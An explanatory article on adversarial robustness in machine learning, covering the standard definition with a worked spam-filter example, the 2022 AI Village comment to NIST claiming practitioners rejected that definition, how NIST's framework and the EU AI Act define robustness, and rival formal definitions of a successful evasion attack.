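# Adversarial robustness: the standard definition, the claim that practitioners have rejected it, and the alternatives

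## The standard definition and the 2022 claim that practitioners rejected it

A machine learning model is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Researchers have studied adversarial robustness since the early 2000s, first on spam filters and later mostly on image classifiers, and have a standard mathematical definition of it. People disagree about whether that definition is useful to those who run models under real attack. In September 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received a comment under the name of AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists who work on AI security. Its author asserted that nearly all practitioners had rejected the definition.

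### Evasion and the attacker's limits

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, in this case spam and harmless. Early learned filters treated an email as a bag of words. They gave each word a weight learned from past mail, added up the weights, and sent the message to the spam folder if the total was high enough. Spammers found that they could leave the sales pitch unchanged and add innocent words until the total came down. *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, a comment submitted to NIST, identifies a 2003 attack of this kind on the filter of Sophos, a security company, as probably the oldest attack on any AI in production. Malware writers do much the same to detectors that sort program files into malicious and benign, except that their altered program must still run and do its damage.

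Researchers call this an evasion attack. The attacker alters an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. The altered input is an adversarial example. Neither term means much without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do, since an attacker without limits could write a different email altogether, or break into the server and edit the filter. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any error or one particular error; a malware defender, for example, may care only about malicious files that pass as benign. They advise assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, an old rule in cryptography, because a design is hard to keep secret.

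Researchers define the attacker's capabilities numerically. A model receives its input as a list of numbers, called features, such as pixel brightnesses or word counts. Researchers choose a way to measure the distance between two such lists, usually one from the family of ℓp norms, and cap how far the attacker may move the input. This cap is the perturbation budget, written ε. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every feature at once, each by up to 0.1. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ0 distance is the number of features changed, which suits features that are either present or absent.

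### The definition

Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its true label, and A(x) for the set of all altered versions of x that the attacker may produce. The model is robust at x if

f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

A model is robust at x if it answers correctly on every input in A(x), the set of versions of x that the attacker can make. When the threat model is a norm with a budget ε, A(x) contains every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. A(x) also contains x itself, so a model that gets x wrong cannot be robust there.

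This is a strict requirement, because a single bad x′ among billions violates it. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss that x′. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, but an attacker doesn't search at random.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, distinguish robustness from a weaker property, stability. A model is stable at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x), whether or not the prediction is correct. They point out that a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly stable but useless. For example, if 40% of incoming mail is spam and a filter flags every message, no attacker can change its answer, so it is stable on 100% of the mail but robust only on the 40% that is spam.

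Papers use the word "robustness" differently. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) use "local robustness" for what Calzavara and colleagues call stability, and they use the true label only when counting the inputs on which a model is both stable and correct. That count is the same under either terminology.

Researchers use that count to score a whole model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every allowed alteration, so it can never be higher than clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is very hard to compute because proving that no x′ within the budget fools a neural network is NP-complete, and the computation required can grow extremely fast as networks get larger. Researchers therefore usually run the best attacks they have and report the share of inputs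 that the model still gets right. As Mangal and colleagues note, that figure is only an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. The alternative is certification, a mathematical proof for each input that no alteration within the budget changes the model's answer. Certification gives a lower bound, because an input without a proof may still be safe.

### A filter with three features

Take a spam filter whose three features run from 0 to 1 and measure sales language (x₁), links (x₂) and ordinary personal wording (x₃). It computes the score

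s(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃ − 1

and flags a message when the score is above zero. A piece of spam with features (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) scores 2.4 + 1.2 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.8, and the filter catches it.

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the spammer lowers the score most by shifting every feature by the full ε, towards less sales language, fewer links and more personal wording. These shifts lower the score by 3ε, 2ε and 4ε, or 9ε in total, so it reaches zero when 9ε = 1.8, at ε = 0.2. The message is then (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), its score is 1.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 − 1 = 0, and it gets through the filter. No smaller ℓ∞ change is enough, so the filter is robust at this message only for budgets below 0.2. For any linear model, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

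A spammer who changed only the third feature would have to raise it by 0.45, more than twice as far. Spreading the change across features allows a smaller shift in each, and the shift needed shrinks as the number of features grows. With a thousand features of weight 1, a shift of 0.01 in each moves the score by 10.

A second message, a legitimate newsletter with features (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), scores −0.5, so the filter correctly lets it through. But a shift of about 0.056 in each feature would get it flagged. The filter's clean accuracy on the two messages is 100%, but its robust accuracy with a budget of 0.1 is 50%, because it is robust on the spam and not on the newsletter. Spammers, however, have nothing to gain from getting a newsletter flagged. If the threat model covers only spam that passes as harmless, robust accuracy returns to 100% with the same filter, messages and budget. A robust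 accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the threat model.

### Where the definition came from

Carlini and colleagues trace the research back to Dalvi and co-authors in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005, who both took spam filtering as a test case. The subject became a large one only after 2013, when Szegedy and co-authors showed that accurate image classifiers went wrong on pictures with changes too slight for a person to notice. In 2015 Goodfellow and co-authors published a quick way to make such pictures, the fast gradient sign method. It shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the model's error, which is what the spammer did above, with a neural network in place of the linear score. They also put the resulting pictures back into the training data. That is adversarial training: training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists such attacks. Madry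 and co-authors then replaced the single shift with many small ones and trained the model against the result. The quantity they wanted to make small was the worst-case loss,

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y) ],

where the loss L is a number for how wrong an answer is. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer average is the defender's.

Distance became so central because research moved from email to pictures. If a change leaves a picture looking the same to a person, the true label has not changed, and a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. Nobody has a formula for "looks the same to a person", so researchers use a small cap on pixel changes, which a computer can check, as a stand-in. Mangal and colleagues defend this stand-in partly because, if a second neural network judged similarity instead, an attacker could fool it along with the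 classifier.

They also report the long-standing complaint that the norm-bounded attacker is too weak, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and too strong, because real attackers rarely control every number that goes into the model. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too, so passing is a minimum requirement but not a guarantee. That seems right for photographs but is much less obvious for malware, where nobody judges a file by its looks. Carlini and colleagues themselves name malware as a case where the change need not be small as long as the program still does its harm. The AI Village commenter also had malware most in mind.

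### The AI Village comment

In 2022 NIST was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST (2022) invited comments on the second draft, and on a companion playbook of suggested actions, by 29 September. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists AI Village among dozens of companies, associations and individuals who replied. AI Village's comment has no named author, and its references give the day of the deadline as the date of access.

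A second version, posted on AI Village's blog as *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, opens with a disclaimer that the text does not reflect the group as a whole: "these are my opinions and this was my response". It doesn't name its author either. NIST therefore received one practitioner's view in the group's name. The previous year's response, *AI Village (AIV) Response to the NIST RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk*, was a joint text that listed Travers, Nikolich and colleagues by name and employer. AI Village filed it on 18 August 2021. In 2022 Travers wrote to NIST separately about the same second draft and welcomed its revised definition of risk.

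One paragraph of the 2022 filing is about robustness, and most of the rest is about time. The commenter argues that most models in use are disposable because the data they meet keeps changing, so a malware model needs retraining every month or so and a spam model perhaps every week. Attackers will eventually get past any model, but a defender can manage how long that takes, which the commenter calls time-to-bypass, and how quickly a repair follows. The model must also raise almost no false alarms. The commenter says a malware detector that is less than 99.99% accurate does more harm than good. On a million harmless files, an error rate of 0.01% means 100 false alarms and 0.1% means 1,000, and a human analyst has to investigate them. Anyone who works to that standard will be wary of a technique that reduces accuracy even slightly.

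In the paragraph on robustness, the commenter writes that robustness "as defined in the academic literature" lowers accuracy (NIST's own draft defined the word more broadly). In malware detection, the commenter says, techniques that increase robustness severely limit the model and can shorten the time needed to bypass it. The commenter then makes the claim at issue: "Nearly all security models and data scientists have rejected this definition of robustness", because they found it counterproductive. ("Models" is presumably a slip for "modellers".) The commenter also worries that a medical model hardened against attack might misdiagnose a patient, and predicts that companies will treat NIST's voluntary recommendations as best practice. The commenter wants NIST to tell executives about the drawbacks of robustness, not to remove it from the framework.

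The two versions differ in ways that affect how much weight to give them. In the filing, the commenter cites two papers for the loss of accuracy, one by Madry and co-authors and one by Carlini and co-authors from 2022, *Certified! Adversarial Robustness for Free*. On the blog, the commenter cites neither, saying only that the loss is well known to data scientists, and lists three works cited instead of seven. The filing describes a model that resists attacks as "often less secure". The blog version adds "from an organizational perspective", which makes the claim narrower and more defensible. A hardened model may resist the attacks it trained on and still leave its owner worse off if it raises more false alarms or takes longer to replace. The sentence about rejection is identical in both versions and has no source in either.

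Majumdar, Butters and Cattell also commented on the draft, in *Comments from AI Vulnerability Database on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, on behalf of a volunteer project that collects failures of AI systems. They share much of the commenter's outlook. They too complain that the playbook omits scheduled retraining, that model owners respond too slowly, and that explaining a model's decisions helps people who want to subvert it. But they do not mention any rejection of the academic definition. This omission proves little, though it does show that not every security-minded reader of the draft thought to make that claim.

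### Four claims and what could test them

The paragraph contains at least four separate claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The commenter first claims that the definition lowers accuracy, or more precisely, that training a model to meet it can. Changing the three-feature filter's constant from −1 to −0.4 shows how. The spam message then scores 2.4, which makes the filter robust on that message even at a budget of 0.25, but the newsletter scores 0.1, so the filter flags it. This is the only one of the four claims with citations, and both cited papers are about image classifiers, so they do not settle what happens in malware detection. However, people who accept the definition also support the claim. Calzavara and colleagues report an "acceptable" loss of accuracy from their own robust models, and Vassilev, in a NIST presentation, lists accuracy and adversarial robustness among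 the pairs of qualities that nobody can maximise together. Mangal and colleagues disagree on the theory, arguing that a model can in principle be perfectly accurate and robust at once if inputs with different labels lie far enough apart. Experiments can measure the loss by training the same kind of model on the same data with and without hardening, but whether the loss is avoidable is a mathematical question. For malware, the most important measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless files that the detector flags, because a small fall in overall accuracy can hide a ruinous rise in false alarms.

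The commenter says only that hardening *can* shorten time-to-bypass, so one well-documented case would be enough to confirm the claim. The commenter offers neither a case nor a mechanism. One possible mechanism is that a hardened model loses accuracy in exchange for resisting small alterations, while real attackers make large ones and benefit from that loss. The direct test is to time attackers against hardened and unhardened versions of the same detector. A laboratory can approximate this, but the records that would settle the question belong to security vendors, and AI Village's *The Spherical Cow of ML Security* remarks that companies do not like to disclose when a model has a problem.

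The claim that nearly all practitioners have rejected the definition is by far the strongest of the four. It is about people, so only surveys, interviews and records of what companies actually deploy can test it. Establishing it would require saying who counts, because "data scientists" might mean the few who build malware detectors or everyone with the job title. It would also require showing that these people knew the definition and turned it down. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) partly supports the commenter, arguing that most companies would probably harm themselves by tackling robustness first. But it also reports, from earlier surveys, that most practitioners are completely unfamiliar with attacks on machine learning, which makes it doubtful that they knew the definition well enough to reject it. Mangal and colleagues, who favour certified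 defences, admit that few have adopted them, but ignorance or a shortage of staff could explain this as well as rejection could.

Practitioners can also reject the definition for one purpose without rejecting it for all. Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to study robustness: to stop a real attacker, to learn a system's worst-case behavior, and to measure how far machines still differ from people. The commenter's complaint is about the first, so a malware analyst could fully agree with it and still want worst-case tests for a self-driving car.

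Finally, the commenter predicted that readers would treat a voluntary framework as a requirement. This prediction can be tested against laws, regulators' guidance, contracts and company filings, and the general worry was reasonable at the time. That same month, the law firm Faegre Drinker made a similar point to its clients in *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022), which observed that earlier NIST frameworks had become the basis of state and federal rules, including New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies. The commenter went further and asserted that makers of medical devices were already using adversarial robustness to comply with NIST's document and a coming EU law. NIST's document was still a draft, the EU law had not passed, and the commenter named no manufacturer.

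## What the risk frameworks say

The AI Village commenter objected to robustness as researchers define it, but the NIST draft they were commenting on defined the word more broadly. NIST rewrote several of the relevant sentences within months, and the EU has since passed a law that puts robustness and resistance to attack in separate paragraphs. These texts show whether anyone was asking practitioners to meet the standard definition and whether NIST's guidance later moved in the direction the commenter wanted, but they can't show what practitioners think.

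### Robustness in the second draft

The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 18 August 2022, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable, safe, fair, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and protective of privacy. Robustness comes under "valid and reliable", alongside accuracy. NIST takes its definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 international technical specification that defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. NIST treats "generalizability" as a synonym. In machine learning, a model generalises if it does well on data it did not train on, and NIST describes systems that fail to generalise as "not robust". It adds that a robust system should minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

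NIST discusses attackers in a different passage, under "secure and resilient". It calls a system resilient if it can "withstand adversarial attacks" or, more generally, unexpected changes in its environment or use. A secure system also protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, and has protocols to avoid attacks or protect against them.

Neither passage contains the standard definition. NIST does not mention altered inputs or a perturbation budget, and it does not ask anyone to report robust accuracy. It gives no formula either, but its definition of robustness can take the same form as the standard one. Let acc(f, D) be the share of inputs that a model f gets right when the inputs come from conditions D, such as one month's email. The framework definition then asks that

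acc(f, D′) ≈ acc(f, D)

for every set of conditions D′ that the system might reasonably meet. This compares averages, whereas the standard definition tests each input against its worst alteration. Suppose a spam filter is right on 98% of January's mail and on 97% of February's, after a change of fashion in newsletters. It has kept its level of performance. Yet if a spammer could get almost any message through by rewording it, the filter's robust accuracy on spam would be close to zero. A hardened filter could fail the other way round, by resisting every rewording and then going badly wrong when the company opens an office in Spain and half its mail arrives in Spanish.

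The two definitions overlap if D′ includes mail that the best possible attacker has altered within a budget. Accuracy on that mail is robust accuracy, so the framework definition would require robust accuracy to stay close to clean accuracy. But it would not set a minimum for either, so a filter with a clean accuracy of 60% and a robust accuracy of 59% would meet it. This is why NIST has to ask for accuracy separately.

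A malware analyst would have agreed with a good deal elsewhere in the draft. NIST wants measures of accuracy to cover false positive rates, which matter more to the commenter than almost anything else. It lists inaccurate but secure systems as undesirable. It also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice", which is close to the commenter's complaint about robustness. NIST does want a system to be reliable for its whole lifetime, but this is compatible with the commenter's view that most models are disposable, because a malware model that its owner replaces every month only needs to be reliable for that month.

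### How a practitioner could read it as a call for hardening

The trouble most likely comes from the phrase "withstand adversarial attacks", which a researcher would also use to describe the aim of adversarial training. NIST describes resilience in two ways a few lines apart, as withstanding an attack and as the ability to "return to normal function after an attack". A detector can meet the second description without the first if malware gets past it on Monday night and the vendor ships a repaired model on Tuesday morning. An engineer who takes "withstand" literally will want a hardened model, while one who reads on to "return" will want a quick repair, which is what the commenter recommends.

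NIST did not fully separate resilience from robustness either. It writes that resilience "has some relationship to robustness" but also covers unexpected or adversarial use of a model or its data. The phrase "a variety of circumstances" in its definition of robustness does not exclude attacks.

A table in the draft could also have led readers to the same interpretation. The table matches NIST's terms to those in other policy documents, and pairs "valid and reliable" with "technical robustness" in the proposed EU AI Act. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace "technical robustness" to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. In those guidelines the term included resilience to attack, which NIST had put under a different heading.

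Other readers also found this part of the draft unclear. Chris McClean, whose annotated copy is on NIST's website, wrote that the section on trustworthiness "feels like a very general overview". He suggested that security and resilience might be controls that reduce risk rather than categories of risk. Majumdar and colleagues objected to pairing "secure" with "resilient" because different kinds of model have different security problems. They worried about a reliable, easy bypass for a malware model, and about something like SQL injection for a generative model, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for ordinary text. They discussed bypasses as a security matter, as NIST had, and did not challenge the definition of robustness.

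The commenter's reading fits one clause about resilience but not what NIST wrote about robustness. The complaint makes more sense as a warning about how readers would interpret the word. An executive who reads that AI should be robust and passes that on to a team of data scientists may well send them to research that defines robustness as withstanding every alteration to an input within a set limit. NIST could have prevented this with one sentence saying it did not mean robustness in that sense.

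### What changed in version 1.0

NIST published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023. The relevant chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), has the same ISO definition of robustness and still treats "generalizability" as a synonym, but the surrounding sentences are different.

| Subject | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | "interdependent factors" | "can be in tension with one another" |
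| What a resilient system withstands | "adversarial attacks" or unexpected changes | "unexpected adverse events" or unexpected changes |
| What a resilient system recovers from | "an attack" | "an unexpected adverse event" |
| What security protocols are for | avoiding attacks or protecting against them | the same, plus responding to attacks and recovering from them |
| Common security concerns | poisoned training data; theft of models and data | the same, plus adversarial examples |

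The remark about tension comes closest to the warning the commenter asked for, that robustness involves a trade-off. But NIST gives no example and doesn't indicate how large the loss might be. When it illustrates trade-offs at the start of the chapter, it uses other pairs, such as privacy against interpretability and accuracy against interpretability. And since robustness still has its broad meaning here, the tension is, strictly speaking, between accuracy and steady performance in varied conditions. A reader who knows the research on adversarial training will recognise the point, but an executive probably won't.

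The changes to resilience may matter more. Its definition no longer mentions "adversarial attacks", which was the draft's best support for the hardening interpretation. The framework now names adversarial examples as a security concern, but NIST does not ask for any particular defence against them. The new wording on security also emphasizes response and recovery as much as prevention, so a vendor who retrains quickly after a bypass can fairly claim to be following it.

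A smaller addition could also help the commenter's side. NIST now wants accuracy measured on realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. For a malware detector, those conditions include people trying to evade it, so testing on last year's files would not be enough. But a test against all mathematically possible alterations would also be unrealistic if malware writers cannot make most of them.

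The texts don't show whether the AI Village comment caused any of this. NIST had dozens of replies to consider, and researchers already knew about the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The wording may change again, because NIST says on its website that it is revising version 1.0.

### Time-to-bypass in the Playbook

NIST's Playbook follows the framework's four functions, which are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. When NIST asked for comments in August 2022, it had drafted only the Govern and Map parts and promised the other two later. The commenter therefore wrote without seeing the Measure part.

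NIST's Playbook page now has a Measure entry on security and resilience, listed as Measure 2.7 in *Framing the Risk Management Framework* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. NIST advises organisations to set up and track security tests and metrics. Its examples are red-teaming (people attacking their own organisation's system to find its weaknesses), the frequency of anomalous events, downtime, "incident response times, time-to-bypass, etc." The commenter had told NIST to care about the last two, and "time-to-bypass" is the commenter's own term.

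The match suggests that the comment may have influenced NIST, but does not prove it. NIST had invited suggestions for the Playbook on a rolling basis, so someone else could have proposed the term. The AI Village comment is not among the six references NIST lists under the entry. One of those references is a 2024 paper, so NIST has edited the entry since the framework came out, and the page alone does not show when NIST added the phrase.

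If the comment had an effect, it did not persuade NIST to drop hardening. In the same entry, NIST recommends "robust ML approaches" as a countermeasure, along with authentication, throttling (limiting how many queries a user may send) and differential privacy (adding noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data). Their stated purpose is to widen the range of conditions in which a system can return to normal. Hardening is therefore one of several means of recovery, a much weaker aim than requiring a correct answer on every allowed input. But NIST then advises organisations to adjust their countermeasures to increase "robustness and resilience to attacks". Here robustness means a defence against attackers, contrary to the definition in NIST's own framework.

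The Playbook only partly meets the complaint about retraining. Majumdar and colleagues, who also wanted scheduled retraining, had found only one relevant line in the 2022 draft, in an appendix, about outdated training data. In the Measure entry on safety, NIST now suggests that organisations stress-test their systems for "concept drift", a change over time in the right answer for a given kind of input. It also suggests measuring how long they take to respond to incidents. Neither that entry nor the one on security lists a retraining schedule among its suggested actions.

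### NIST's report on adversarial machine learning

NIST also publishes a technical report, AI 100-2, that is much closer to the research literature. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems and the known defences against them. It describes robustness as the property of systems that can withstand "security and privacy challenges". These include evasion, attacks that corrupt a model's training data, attacks that extract private information from a model, and prompt injection. Its description is broader than the standard definition, because a model could answer correctly on every altered input and still leak its training data.

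According to NIST's report on attacks, its concepts of security, resilience and robustness come from the AI Risk Management Framework. But the report uses "robustness" to mean withstanding attackers, which is hard to reconcile with version 1.0 of the framework. There, a system is robust if it performs steadily in varied conditions, and attacks fall under security and resilience. A company that followed both NIST documents would be using one word for two properties.

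Later in the report, Vassilev and colleagues use a third meaning of robustness. When they discuss trade-offs, they equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with "worst-case performance". This is the standard definition without the notation. The report's eight-page glossary has an entry for "adversarial example" but none for robustness.

The report does give the warning that the commenter wanted. Vassilev and colleagues single out three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up under testing, and each has a price:

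- Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. It is also expensive, because the developer has to generate new attacks throughout training.
- Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times over and takes the model's most common answer, also costs accuracy. In return it gives a mathematical guarantee for some inputs.
- Formal verification, another route to certification, takes a great deal of computation and does not scale well to large networks.

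They conclude that designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate "remains an open problem". They add that detecting anomalies in security data requires very low rates of both false alarms and missed attacks, and that trying to meet all these demands at once leaves models open to attack. The commenter describes malware detection in similar terms.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest using Pareto optimality, an idea from economics, to choose between accuracy and robustness. An option is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve it on one measure without making it worse on another. For example, three malware detectors might have clean accuracies of 99.99% (A), 99.9% (B) and 99.8% (C), and robust accuracies of 30%, 60% and 50%. There is no reason to buy C, because B is better on both measures. Pareto optimality can't settle the choice between A and B, because each is better on one measure. A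 vendor who accepts the commenter's 99.99% threshold has to take A, however much more robust B is, while someone guarding a system that handles few files and attracts determined attackers might prefer B. Vassilev and colleagues leave this decision to each organisation and don't recommend how much risk to accept.

NIST's statements about the trade-off between accuracy and robustness vary in strength. Vassilev says in his slides that it is impossible to maximise both, whereas Vassilev and colleagues write in one place that the trade-off is "inherent" and in another that maximising everything "may not be possible". The last wording is safer, given the theoretical objection from Mangal and colleagues. All three statements support the commenter's first claim, that hardening can reduce accuracy. None of them includes the claim that practitioners have rejected the definition, and the report treats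 adversarial training as one of the most promising defences available.

Vassilev and colleagues admit that the vocabulary is unsettled. They write that the study of attacks on machine learning neither fully addresses any one characteristic of trustworthy AI nor falls entirely within one, and that the relationship between the two is still being worked out. This fits NIST's own documents, which have classified resistance to attack under resilience, security and robustness within three years.

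### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, so its wording has consequences that NIST's does not. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle.

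Paragraph 4 of the article, on robustness, requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system itself or its surroundings. The European Commission's text suggests technical redundancy as one way to do this, including backups and fail-safe plans. That advice only makes sense if robustness concerns accidents. A second copy of a spam filter protects a company when a server crashes, but a message reworded to fool the filter will fool both copies.

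Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity, including adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks. Solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. The law therefore covers the kind of attack in the standard definition, but under cybersecurity rather than robustness, and it does not require a model to be right on every altered input. On a natural reading, a provider could meet at least part of the duty by detecting attacks early and replacing the model quickly.

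Nolte and colleagues match "robustness" in the Act to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, meaning steady performance despite noise or a shift in the data. They match adversarial robustness to the Act's "cybersecurity". In their example, a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, which changes how the images look. A diagnostic model that still performs well on the new images is robust in the Act's sense. If someone tampers with an image so that the model misses a tumour, that is a cybersecurity problem under the Act, although a machine learning researcher would call it a failure of robustness.

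The AI Act does not apply this division consistently. Recital 27, part of its introductory explanation, still uses "technical robustness" for resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Nolte and colleagues regard this as a remnant of the 2019 guidelines, because the European Commission moved attacks to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal. Recitals are not strictly binding, so Article 15 should prevail, but anyone who starts with the recitals will get the other meaning. The division also differs from the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, in which cybersecurity covers accidental as well as deliberate threats. Under the AI Act, a system certified under the older law can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. The certificate may therefore also deal with accidents that the AI Act assigns to robustness.

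Nolte and colleagues identify two further gaps that bear on the commenter's worries. The Act regulates whole systems, while most robustness research concerns models. This could help practitioners, because query limits or a human check might protect a system whose model is easy to fool. They also find that Article 15 does not explain how accuracy should factor into measuring robustness and cybersecurity. The article does not mention, as NIST does, that accuracy and robustness can conflict. However, providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so customers could see if hardening made a product less accurate.

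None of these duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products listed in Annex I, which already have their own EU safety laws. Both artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* and the CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* give these dates.

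These dates weaken the commenter's claim that medical device makers were already using adversarial robustness to comply. Nolte and colleagues, writing before the amendment, place medical devices in the Annex I group. If the devices still belong there, Article 15 will not bind their makers until almost six years after the commenter wrote. Some manufacturers may have started early, since companies prepare for laws in advance and the EU proposal had been public since 2021. But that proposal already put resilience to attack under cybersecurity, and NIST had stated in its draft that the framework was "not a compliance mechanism". Neither text required manufacturers to harden their models, so one that hardened a diagnostic model in 2022 to satisfy them was relying on its own interpretation.

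The commenter's broader fear, that advice turns into obligation, is more likely to come true through technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the European Commission has approved for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the Act. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write such standards, including on robustness and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025, though they expected the work to take a few years. If the cybersecurity standard sets a minimum robust accuracy, the academic definition will become something close to a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The wording of Article 15 would equally allow a standard that judges providers on how quickly they notice an attack and repair the damage.

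### The definitions side by side

| Text | What "robustness" means | Where deliberate attacks belong |
|---|---|---|
| Research literature (standard definition) | Correct answers on every altered input the attacker is allowed to make | In robustness itself |
| NIST, second draft of the framework, 2022 | Steady performance in varied circumstances; also "generalizability" | Resilience and security |
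| NIST, version 1.0, 2023 | The same | Security, which names adversarial examples; resilience covers adversarial use |
| NIST, Playbook entry on security | Not defined, but used of attacks | Security and resilience, with time-to-bypass and response time among the metrics |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Withstanding attacks on security and privacy; elsewhere, worst-case performance | In robustness itself |
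| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Cybersecurity |
| EU AI Act, Recital 27 | "Technical robustness", including resilience to attempts to alter a system's use or performance | In robustness itself |

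## Theory: rival formal definitions and the accuracy trade-off

Like regulators, researchers who prove theorems about evasion attacks use "robustness" for several properties, with at least three formal definitions. A perfect classifier can fail two of them, and a classifier can satisfy one of the three at an input where all its answers are wrong. The choice of definition also matters for the AI Village commenter's first claim, that robustness reduces accuracy, because the best-known proof of that trade-off relies on one of these definitions and on a particular kind of data.

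### Three definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted out the definitions that researchers were using. In each of them the attacker changes an input x into a nearby input x′. The definitions differ in what they compare the model's answer f(x′) with. Write c(x) for the true label of x. The attack succeeds

- under *prediction change* if f(x′) ≠ f(x), meaning that the model changes its answer;
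- under *corrupted instance* if f(x′) ≠ c(x), meaning that the answer is wrong for the original input;
- under *error region* if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning that the answer is wrong for the altered input.

A model is robust at x if no x′ within the budget counts as a successful attack. Under the prediction-change definition of success, this property is what Calzavara and colleagues call stability, and under the corrupted-instance definition, it is the standard definition of robustness. The error-region definition also requires the true label of x′, an input that may not have existed until the attacker made it.

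An example on the number line shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the correct label for a number x is "positive" if x is at least 0, and each classifier predicts "positive" when x is above some threshold.

| Case | Classifier's threshold | x | ε | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (perfect) | 0.05 | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
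| C | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In case A, the attacker can move the input from 0.05 to −0.05, where the correct label is negative. The perfect classifier's output changes to match, so it fails two of the definitions without making a mistake. In case B, the attacker can move the input anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25. The classifier outputs "negative" across that whole range, so it is stable but wrong throughout. In case C, the classifier outputs "positive" everywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. It meets the standard definition, although the correct label below zero is negative.

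Diochnos and colleagues show when the three definitions agree. If no allowed change alters the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. If the model also classifies the original input correctly, the prediction-change definition agrees with them. Both conditions are reasonable for photographs and very small budgets. A norm with a budget does not guarantee that the true label stays the same, but a malware researcher can write that requirement into the threat model by admitting only altered files that still do their damage, and can check it by running each file on an isolated computer.

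### How far apart the definitions can be

Diochnos and colleagues measured the gap for monotone conjunctions, one of the simplest kinds of rule. Each input is a list of n features that are on or off, and the rule answers "yes" only if every feature on a chosen list is on. For example, a crude malware signature flags a file only if it contacts a server, encrypts documents and deletes backups. The researchers measured robustness as the average number of features that an attacker has to flip, starting from a random input.

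Let |f| be the number of features in the learned rule and |c| the number in the true rule. Under prediction change, the average is exactly |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|). Under corrupted instance, it lies between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2. Under error region, it is infinite if the learned rule is exactly right, and otherwise lies between min(|f|, |c|)/16 and min(|f|, |c|) + 1. The length of the true rule therefore matters only under the error-region definition.

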